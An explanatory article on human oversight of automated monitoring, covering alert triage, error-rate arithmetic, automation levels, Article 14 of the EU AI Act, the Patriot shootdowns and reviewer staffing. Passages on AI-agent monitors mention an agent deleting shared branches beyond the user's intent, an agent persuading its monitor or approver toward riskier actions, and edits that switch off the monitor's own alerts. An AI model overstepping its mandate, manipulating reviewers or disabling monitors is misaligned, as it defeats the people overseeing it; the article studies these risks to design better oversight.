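# Human oversight of automated monitoring systems and analyst workload

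## What the monitor does and what the human does

In human oversight of automated monitoring, people supervise software that raises an alert when it detects a likely problem. Hospitals use such software to monitor vital signs and medical images, airports use it to screen baggage, and companies use it to monitor their computer networks. More recently, companies have also used it to monitor AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as editing files or making payments, with little human direction. The software does the monitoring because there is far too much for people to check themselves. It makes mistakes, though, so people stay involved to catch them, and also to decide what to do about alerts and take responsibility for those decisions.

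The monitor is the software that examines another system's behaviour and flags or blocks what looks harmful. An alert is a flag that needs a decision, and the reviewer is the person who makes it. Security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's networks, call this person an analyst. Triage means sorting alerts by urgency and deciding which to close, investigate or pass on.

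### The path of one alert

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a user who asked Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

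In auto mode, fixed rules let harmless operations run without review, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project folder. Everything else goes to the monitor, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the monitor so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. The monitor first makes a quick decision to allow or block the command. If it decides to block, it reviews the command again, this time reasoning at length. If it still finds the command harmful, the command does not run, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session.

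Elsewhere the alert usually reaches a person sooner. It joins a queue until a reviewer opens it, looks up the surrounding facts, and either closes it or acts on it. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. When the monitor flags a possible compliance violation, the reviewer has to work out whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as skill at triage.

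Oversight can fail to stop a harmful event at any point on this path. The logs may not record the event, the monitor may not flag it, the reviewer may close the alert, or the response may come after the damage.

### Judging the watched system and judging the monitor

The reviewer who opens the alert about the deleted branches has to decide whether the agent's action was harmful. Judging whether the monitor works well is a separate task that needs different evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two as real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, and systemic oversight, which looks at many cases together and leads to retraining or redesign. It also adds a compliance layer for legal and contractual duties. In the paper's hospital example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects the tool's report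 on one patient, a clinical safety officer tracks its errors over time, and the clinical lead can suspend its use for some conditions.

A monitor is itself an automated system, so it also needs this second kind of attention. Gaube and colleagues' template for documenting oversight therefore has organisations record how their warning software might fail, for example because data arrives late.

Reviewing alerts is easily confused with evaluating the monitor because the reviewer seems to be doing both. Someone who has closed two hundred false alerts this week has learned a lot about the monitor's false alerts but nothing about the events it didn't flag, since those never reached the queue. If that person asks for a less sensitive setting, the request may be right, but the reviewer's own work can't show how much more harm the monitor would miss. Studying the monitor's statistics every quarter,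 on the other hand, happens too late to stop a harmful action on the day it occurs.

One person may hold both roles. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, accept that this is sometimes unavoidable but warn that someone who is part of a process loses critical distance from it. They propose having a structurally independent person at the systemic or compliance level.

### Counting the errors

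Judging a monitor starts with four counts. In this invented case the monitor examined 1,000 events, and 100 of them were harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Five measures follow from the table:

- The base rate is the share of all monitored events that are truly harmful: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
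- Recall is the share of harmful events that the monitor catches: 80 of 100, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the miss rate, or false-negative rate.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that the monitor wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are true: 80 of 125, or 64%.
- The false-alarm share is the share of alerts that are false: 45 of 125, or 36%.

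Recall and the false-positive rate describe how often the monitor flags each kind of event. The mix of real and false alarms in the reviewer's queue, measured by precision and the false-alarm share, also depends on the base rate.

Researchers use "false alarm rate" for both the 5% and the 36%, so it is safest to check the denominator of any reported rate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, collected definitions used in research on intrusion detection, the automated search for attacks on a network. Stefan Axelsson, whose 2000 paper brought the problem of rare attacks to the field's attention, meant the false-positive rate. Others mean the share of alarms that are false. Some even include missed attacks in the numerator, though a missed attack raises no alarm. Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, write that intrusion detection systems often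 have false alarm rates above 95%, meaning the share of alarms. A monitor with that share of false alarms may still be worth having, but one that flagged 95% of harmless traffic would be useless. Erbacher also found a survey that compared rates from several papers even though they had used different formulas.

Accuracy, the share of all events that the monitor classifies correctly, misleads in another way. A monitor that never flagged anything would score 90% on the table above. Erbacher rejects the measure altogether for security work because harmless events far outnumber attacks.

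### A company with 100,000 actions a day

Base rates are far lower in real deployments than in the table. Suppose a company's AI agents take 100,000 actions a day and 10 are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. (At this rate, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.) The company's monitor catches 83% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest, and every flag goes to a reviewer as an alert.

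The company is invented, but its error rates come from Anthropic's tests of the Claude Code monitor. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real commands from its own employees' sessions. The monitor missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The tests also don't establish a base rate of harmful actions, because Anthropic chose the 52 actions for being harmful. The figure of 10 a day is therefore an assumption, and a different company could easily have 1 or 100.

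In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the dangerous operation but wrongly treated it as authorised, because the user had said something that sounded like permission but did not cover that action. A reviewer who is not the user may also have trouble telling what the user agreed to.

Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a higher catch rate, 89%. The test used planted commands that were plainly dangerous, which are probably easier to catch than real cases of overreach, and Anthropic gave no false-positive rate with the result.

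### How well a reviewer discriminates, and how readily

The same four boxes can hold a reviewer's verdicts. Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, explains these verdicts by the reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they tell harmful events from harmless ones, and their response bias, which is how ready they are to say "harmful". *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the theory as a framework for studying the people who oversee AI.

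The distinction matters because a catch rate alone does not separate sensitivity from readiness to escalate. A nervous reviewer who escalates half the queue will catch more harm than a calm colleague and waste more time, without being any better at telling the cases apart. Poor sensitivity calls for better information or training. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, ask whether the relevant cues reach the person, and whether the person notices them and reads them correctly. Readiness depends more on what people expect to find and on the consequences they face for a mistake in either direction.

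Both quantities apply to software as well. Claude Code's quick check wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding the slower second look changes these figures to 0.4% and 17%. The full monitor blocks less readily, but it is also better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. On the theory's usual assumptions (two bell curves of equal width), a quick check strict enough to wrongly flag only 0.4% of harmless actions would catch about 59% of harmful ones, compared with the 83% measured for the full monitor.

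The theory requires a right answer to score each verdict against, but competent people may disagree about what that answer is in a case like the bank's, where the issue is whether a judgement was discriminatory.

### What makes supervision meaningful

A person can have one of three roles in relation to an automated system. A person in the loop must decide before anything proceeds. A person on the loop watches the system act by itself and stops or reverses it when needed. An observer reads records or summaries, takes no part in individual decisions, and has at most an emergency stop. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. Terminology varies, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance.

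Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not ensure reliable oversight, and that designers of AI agents rarely ask whether the person can do the job. For example, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves an agent's general plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later command.

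*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful account of what the person needs. It takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and derives four conditions from that.

The person must have the power to change the outcome. Someone who can only watch lacks this power, and so does someone with what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. The person must also have access to information about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which interventions would help. This knowledge need only be good enough for the task.

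Self-control, the third condition, means being able to choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. If overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails, but the person isn't particularly at fault. Finally, the person's intentions must fit the role. A recruiter who must both fill a post with the best candidate and guard against unfair rankings may find that the two duties conflict.

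An experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026 shows how a reviewer can meet some of the conditions but not others. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The testers could see the command and refuse it, so they did not obviously lack power or basic access to the facts. They more likely lacked attention or motivation, which would fit the fall in the refusal rate from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The result calls for some caution because the testers had no project of their own to protect, and Anthropic published the figure to support making its automated monitor the default. Developers guarding their own work might do better, but they would have to refuse far more often for this kind of approval to be a dependable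 safeguard.

Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because they say it varies with the setting. Others define effectiveness by results. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) asks for a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, and Gaube and colleagues ask whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The two approaches work best together, because results show that supervision is failing and the four conditions help to find out why.

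### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law addresses most of these conditions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so many monitors fall outside it. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated judgement without enough checking. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

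Sterz and colleagues find that the list in Article 14 covers power, self-control and access to the facts. Little in it corresponds directly to fitting intentions, and it mentions the system's output but not its input, which a reviewer may need just as much. Baum and Laux still consider Article 14 an improvement on the EU's older data protection law because it requires a real capacity to intervene. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and on that wording, having a person approve everything without looking might be enough to avoid the restriction.

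The duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed them. An annotated online edition of *Article 14* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices. Even then, the oversight measures need only be "appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 does not limit how many alerts one person may face or set a minimum time for judging each one.

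## Deciding whether the human acts before, during or after

How long a reviewer has to judge an alert depends mostly on whether the system waits for an answer. The easiest way to tell the three positions apart (in the loop, on the loop and observer) is to ask what happens if the reviewer does nothing, whether because they are at lunch, behind on other alerts or haven't seen the message.

| | In the loop (before) | On the loop (during) | Observer (after) |
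|---|---|---|---|
| If the person does nothing | The action does not happen | The action goes ahead | The action stands, along with whatever followed from it |
| Time to decide | As long as the work can wait | From the warning until the harm | Unlimited, but too late to prevent anything |
| What the person sees | One proposed action and the reason for the flag | A live display, with alerts for some actions | Logs, samples and summaries |
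| Typical failure | Approving without looking, or a backlog that stops the work | Noticing too late, or not understanding the situation in time | Nobody reads the records, or the damage is already done |

A monitor can recommend, holding an agent's command until a reviewer decides whether to let it run. It can act and let a person reverse the action, for example by disconnecting a laptop that seems to be infected and letting an analyst reconnect it. Or it can act and report what it blocked in a weekly summary for someone to read. Claude Code's monitor comes close to this last arrangement, since a person gets involved only after repeated blocks. When a monitor acts by itself, people usually hear about its wrong blocks because someone complains, such as the owner of the disconnected laptop, but nobody complains about an attack it let through.

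The monitor's response and the event that triggered it are separate actions, and a reviewer may come before one and after the other. Suppose an analyst must approve the isolation of a server that shows signs of malware. The analyst acts before the isolation but after the attack has begun, and the attack continues while the request waits. Delay is dangerous here, whereas an agent's command that the monitor has put on hold can usually wait overnight. A design therefore needs separate defaults for the watched action and the monitor's response.

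### The scales behind the terms

In 1978, long before AI agents existed, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of how remote operators of undersea vehicles could share control with a computer. In the version that later researchers usually cite, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 up it acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

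The step from level 5 to level 6 is the important one for oversight because, if a reviewer misses the message, the action does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

However, a single number can't describe a whole system. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000) divided automation into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Hospital software might pick up abnormal readings, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run the infusion pump. The hospital could automate the diagnosis completely but leave the choice of treatment to a doctor. The company with 100,000 agent actions a day has little choice but to automate the first two stages, because nobody could read that much, but it can still decide whether a person or the software chooses the response.

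More recent scales deal with AI agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

- An operator directs the work, and the agent helps when asked.
- A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over its tasks at any time.
- A consultant gives advice and preferences to an agent that leads the work. The consultant can pause it or request changes but may be unable to take control.
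- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action.
- An observer can read the activity logs and has an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise influence the agent.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, and can let a weak one run alone on simple tasks. They consider the approver's role suitable where the agent makes many low-stakes decisions, but warn that a disengaged approver may approve actions without scrutiny. An agent with aims of its own could exploit this by gradually persuading the approver to accept riskier actions. The observer's switch shuts off all activity, so an observer who suspects a single mistake has to decide whether it is worth stopping everything.

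This scale is a proposal. Feng and colleagues sketch a test in which an agent first attempts tasks alone and then gets increasing help until it succeeds, but they report no results from it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risks of agents that companies build for their own use, has nevertheless adopted the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

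*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of automation. At Level 0, analysts do everything by hand. At Level 1, software scores alerts and suggests actions. At Level 2, it prepares a response but waits for approval before a serious step such as isolating a critical server. At Level 3, the software removes phishing emails and isolates infected computers by itself, while analysts supervise and handle uncertain cases. At Level 4, it runs the whole response, while analysts audit it and set policy.

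Mohsin and colleagues also give a formula for how much autonomy a task should have:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here C is the task's complexity, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the software, all between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. Take a task with complexity 0.5, risk 0.8 and weights of 0.5 each. With trust at 0.2, autonomy is 0.48, which is Level 2. Raising trust to 0.8 gives 0.87, between Levels 3 and 4. It is sensible to give software more autonomy as analysts come to trust it, but the formula is better suited to starting a discussion than to setting a level, because it gives full autonomy at complete trust however risky the task is and leaves out whether anyone can undo the action.

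Mohsin and colleagues gave the SOC framework a limited trial by using an AI assistant called CyberAlly in exercises where four attackers and ten defenders fought over a simulated port. CyberAlly worked mostly at Level 2 and gained more independence as the analysts came to trust it. The share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. Analysts had to reverse some blocks that the assistant had made in error. The results are promising, but the case study describes no control group, so practice may explain part of the gain. The defenders also changed the assistant's level during the exercises, which makes it hard to tell which level helped.

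The labels are unreliable. Mohsin and colleagues call their Level 3 "human-in-the-loop" but describe analysts who supervise from on the loop. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such definitions, includes one scale on which the AI is the "consultant" and another on which the user is. Two teams that agree on "human in the loop" may mean different things by it unless they also write down what happens when nobody answers.

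### What more automation does to the person

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on the older levels and stages. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, counting both higher levels and later stages as "more", and correlated people's results with that ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean that a result always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell.

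| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance of person and machine together | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when the person had to take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore helped while it worked but hurt when it failed. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the farther they fall. The workload result is the weakest of the four and narrowly missed statistical significance. Workload fell in six experiments, didn't change in four, and rose strongly in two, so managers can't count on automation to reduce reviewers' workload.

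The effect of the degree of automation was much stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects the action. In these experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with recovery from failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and they recommend keeping people involved in that choice wherever recovery matters. They found no intermediate degree of automation that improved routine performance without worsening recovery.

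On this evidence, a reviewer who picks the response to each alert should cope better with a failing monitor than one who only watches it respond. The size of the advantage is unclear because few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues used only the order of the results. Most participants were students. The recovery measure also included complete breakdowns, when the automation stopped and people had to do the job by hand. Monitors more often get individual cases wrong and keep running, so the reviewer gets no sign of the failure.

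Researchers also dispute whether the trade-off exists outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for it among expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scale simulator and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues objected that the simulation and its measures could not support so strong a conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their doubts in a reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). In a separate exchange, they question whether such experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. The trade-off is a good reason to rehearse failures with one's own reviewers, but the averages are a poor basis for choosing a level of automation.

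### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired in self-defence. FlightGlobal reported that the operators were newly trained and that the battery was working on its own because vital parts of its communications equipment were still in transit. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the official findings to Parliament, stressed that no single cause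 was to blame, though one factor was the failure of the Tornado's own identification equipment. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry also criticised the software's loose criteria for recognising such missiles, and noted that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had held fire a little longer, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the software to reclassify it.

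According to the British account, the crew decided to fire, which formally puts them in the loop. But requiring a crew's approval differs little from giving them a veto when they have a minute to decide and cannot check the screen against anything else.

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory who had worked with Patriot for over 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* what happened after the Tornado shootdown. Commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired without a further command. The interceptor hit a US Navy F-18.

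Operators could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board concluded that there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight. In principle, the officer had two chances to stop the attack, by keeping the launchers on standby and then by aborting the missile. But he had either forgotten or never known what his order would do, and he had only seconds to find out. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, he had the power to intervene but lacked the knowledge.

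The two shootings made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. The other nine engagements were against real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged eight of these to be successes and the ninth a probable success. It attributed part of the problem to Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a war with some 41,000 friendly flights and only nine hostile missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very small error rate could lead to one being shot down.

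After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force moved the human decision earlier by requiring its specific permission for every Patriot shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so the rule took Patriot "out of the fight", as Hawley puts it. Luckily, no more missiles came. The investigators' longer-term advice went beyond authority to fire. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* lists the Army research team's two main recommendations, which were to redesign the automation around effective operator control and to reconsider how much expertise a crew needs.

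Official policy had required "positive human control" of such systems for years, but nobody had clearly defined the term. Hawley writes that in practice a "warm body" at the controls was enough to meet the requirement.

### Can an oversight requirement do harm?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks this kind of requirement can be worse than useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms in public decisions. His first objection is that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies depend on. In the research he reviews, people often fail to notice when an algorithm is wrong and sometimes overrule it when it is right.

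His second objection is that the requirement lets an agency use an unreliable or controversial algorithm that it would normally have to defend. If the agency can promise that an official will check every result, the algorithm looks acceptable without having improved. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official rather than the vendor or the managers who bought the system. The proposed reprimand in the Patriot case fits this pattern.

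Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would review that justification before the agency adopts the system. Green doesn't conclude that people should be removed from the process.

Weak oversight still helps if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, because a reviewer who finds one error in five spares some people a wrong decision. But if the promise of a reviewer got the algorithm approved, the proper comparison is with having no algorithm, and the four errors in five that the reviewer misses count against the policy. Much of the disagreement arises because people have different situations in mind, and which one applies varies from case to case.

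Another reply is that Green's evidence counts only against badly designed oversight. Article 14 supports this up to a point, since it requires a real capacity to intervene, and designers can aim to meet the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out. But if oversight works only when it is well designed, somebody has to show that a particular design works, which is what Green is asking for.

Green's argument applies to the system being monitored, even where it doesn't apply to the monitor itself. He wrote about governments that make decisions about people, while many monitors only add scrutiny to software that is already running. But a company may give an agent access to its customer database because "a human approves every deletion", and the approval then serves to justify the access. The company should test its approvers before relying on them, given how few of the testers in Anthropic's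 permission study refused a dangerous command.

### A procedure for choosing

The timing of human oversight is easiest to decide separately for each kind of action, because the same agent may edit files, send messages and delete records. Four checks, applied in order, are enough to decide most cases.

1. **Reversibility.** Can someone undo the action completely, and have they ever tried? A backup that nobody has restored doesn't count.
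2. **Time to harm.** Add up how long it takes to notice the action, judge it and undo it. If reviewers open an alert after 15 minutes on average, need 5 to judge it and 10 to reverse the action, they need half an hour. Where harm begins after ten minutes, a person who is nominally on the loop is really an observer.
3. **Volume.** Can the available people make this many decisions with care? Approving all 100,000 daily actions at ten seconds each would take about 278 hours of work a day.
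4. **The reviewer's knowledge.** Does this person know enough, or can they find out enough, to tell a harmful case from a harmless one in the time they have?

The first two checks determine when the human should act. If people can reverse the action before harm begins, it can go ahead while someone watches. If nothing serious can happen until a later step, someone can review it afterwards. If people can't undo it in time, someone has to decide beforehand. The last two checks show whether the company can provide that oversight. If it can't, relabelling the reviewer doesn't help, and the company has to make the action reversible, reduce the number of cases, find a reviewer who knows more, or take the action away from the agent.

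When waiting is dangerous, as it was for Patriot, neither approval nor a veto may be workable, and people have to decide in advance by setting narrow limits on what the system may do by itself. Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, where operators who tried to handle each one would be overwhelmed, but he objects to it in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

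A human has to approve the deletion of a production database, the live one that customers depend on, before it happens. Deletion stops the service within seconds, and even a good backup may take hours to restore and lack the latest entries. If nobody answers the request, it should expire as a refusal. These deletions are rare, so reviewing each one adds little work. But a general reviewer may not know whether a database named "customers-old" is still in use, so the request should go to the person responsible for the database. It should show the database's exact name, when anyone last used it and when someone last tested the backup.

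*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) usefully separates what an agent may take part in from how independently it may act. The agent could be allowed to find unused databases and draft the deletion but not to carry it out. Better still, the company could make "delete" mean "disconnect now, erase in 30 days". If the agent chose the wrong database, the service would still stop, but someone could reconnect the database in minutes and the data would not be permanently lost.

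Nobody can reliably recall an email once it has left the company, and the harm may begin as soon as the recipient opens it. This favors approval before sending, but an agent may send hundreds of messages a day, and few people will read that many carefully. It makes sense for a person to approve only messages that go to a new outside address, carry an attachment or commit the company to something. Routine messages to colleagues can go out immediately, and someone can read a sample later.

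For the messages in between, a ten-minute delay before sending lets a reviewer stop a message, but only if they check the queue within that time. If they check it once an hour, the delay only makes the email late. The best reviewer is usually the person who asked for the message, because they know what it should say and who should receive it. Someone in a central team could spot a leaked password but might well miss a wrong price.

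An agent can edit files under version control without asking first and leave a record of its changes, as Claude Code does inside the project folder. A programmer can restore the old text in a minute or two, and a bad edit normally does nothing until someone runs or releases the code. Before release, a programmer who knows the code reviews all the changes together, and nothing goes out without their approval. They make one decision instead of being interrupted dozens of times.

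The same edit needs approval beforehand if saving the file releases it automatically, or if the project is public and the edit might contain a password. Restoring the old version would not protect an exposed password, because other people may already have copied it. Edits to a file that holds the monitor's own settings also need approval beforehand, since a harmful one could switch off the alert that would have reported it.

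## Estimating the alerts and the people needed to read them

Whether there are enough people to judge every alert carefully is partly a matter of arithmetic. The number of alerts depends on how many events the monitor examines, how many of them are harmful and how often the monitor is wrong. The number of reviewers needed to handle those alerts depends on how long each one takes to judge and how long it can safely wait.

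### Precision from the base rate

Suppose a monitor examines N events with base rate b, and has recall R and false-positive rate F. There are Nb harmful events, so the monitor raises NbR true alerts. There are N(1 − b) harmless events, so it also raises N(1 − b)F false ones. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

This is Bayes' rule. It converts recall, the chance that a harmful event raises an alert, into precision, the chance that an alert is for a harmful event. For the company with 100,000 agent actions a day, b is 0.0001, R is 0.83 and F is 0.004, so the monitor raises about 8 true alerts and 400 false ones a day, and its precision is 2%.

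The odds that an action is harmful are about 1 to 10,000 before the monitor examines it and about 1 to 48 once the monitor has flagged it, which is roughly 200 times higher. A precision of 2% therefore doesn't make this a bad monitor. Most alerts are still false because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones.

People who estimate such probabilities by intuition tend to ignore the base rate, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives a medical example. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

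### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson applied the same reasoning to a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. He assumed that each day it produces 1,000,000 audit records, which are log entries of what users and programs do, and has two attempted intrusions, each affecting about 10 records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them harmful, for a base rate of 0.002%. One security officer, who probably has other duties, deals with the alarms.

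Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. On an average day it would raise two true alarms and one false one. If it caught 70% of intrusions instead, its precision (the share of its alarms that are true) would fall only to 58%. But if its false-positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day and its precision would be 2% at best. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited mainly by how well it avoids false alarms, because recognising more attacks improves precision much less.

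He then compared this requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. The best of the detectors that look for known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirement, though he doubted that the results would carry over to real networks.

The calculation is sound, but the requirement depends on a judgement about people. Axelsson believed that the officer would soon ignore a detector if half its alarms were false, even with time to investigate them all. He had no experiments from computer security to support this, so he relied on research in places such as power stations and paper mills, and called for more work. He also assumed the rate of two intrusions a day. An organisation could use a detector with a precision of 2%, which Axelsson would reject, if it had enough staff and they kept reading the alerts.

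The invented company has as many events a day as Axelsson's installation and five times as many harmful ones. Its monitor's false-positive rate is 400 times the rate he asked for. For half of its alerts to be true, the company would have to reduce that rate from 0.4% to about 0.008%, so that only one harmless action in 12,000 triggered an alert.

### From alerts to reviewers

If each of the 408 daily alerts takes 10 minutes to judge, the company needs about 68 hours of reviewing a day. Suppose a reviewer has six productive hours in a working day, after breaks, meetings and handovers. At 100% utilisation, where reviewers spend all of that time on alerts, the company would need just over 11 reviewers. It would need 12 at 95% utilisation and 17 at 70%.

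Because the 10 harmful actions a day are an assumption, the table also gives the results for 1 and 100.

| Harmful actions a day | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Hours of reading | Reviewers at 95% | Reviewers at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 400 | 0.2% | 67 | 12 | 16 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 400 | 2% | 68 | 12 | 17 |
| 100 | 83 | 400 | 17% | 80 | 15 | 20 |

The size of the team hardly depends on the number of harmful actions, because nearly all the work comes from false alerts. But reviewers find much less for their effort when harmful actions are rare. They read for about an hour per true alert when there are 100 harmful actions a day, about eight hours when there are 10, and 80 hours when there is one. A company can therefore plan its staffing without knowing the base rate well, but it needs a better estimate to tell whether the staffing is worth the money.

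The false-positive rate affects staffing much more. The borrowed figure of 0.4% is based on only about 40 wrongly flagged commands, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 0.5%. Across that range, the company would need between 13 and 21 reviewers at 70% utilisation.

The ten minutes per alert is also an assumption. If reviewers could close a false alert in two minutes but needed an hour for a true one, the day's alerts would take under 22 hours and six reviewers would be enough. The company should time its own reviewers on a sample of alerts before it hires anyone. To have 17 reviewers on duty every day, it must employ 24 on five-day weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness.

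### Why alerts wait

A team of 12 can get through the day's reading, but a team of 17 would leave alerts waiting for less time, because alerts arrive at irregular times. When many arrive together, some have to wait, and reviewers can't use a quiet half-hour to judge alerts that haven't arrived yet. The busier the reviewers are, the less chance they have to catch up.

For a single reviewer, queueing theory gives a simple formula for the average time between an alert's arrival and the verdict:

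waiting plus service time = service time / (1 − utilisation)

Service time is how long the reviewer spends on one alert, here 10 minutes.

| Utilisation | Alerts arriving per hour | Average time to a verdict | Average number of open alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.2 | 33 minutes | 2.3 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 100 minutes | 9 |
| 95% | 5.7 | 200 minutes | 19 |

Raising a reviewer's workload from 90% to 95% of capacity adds less than one alert every three hours but doubles the average time to a verdict. At 100%, the backlog keeps growing and the average never stabilizes.

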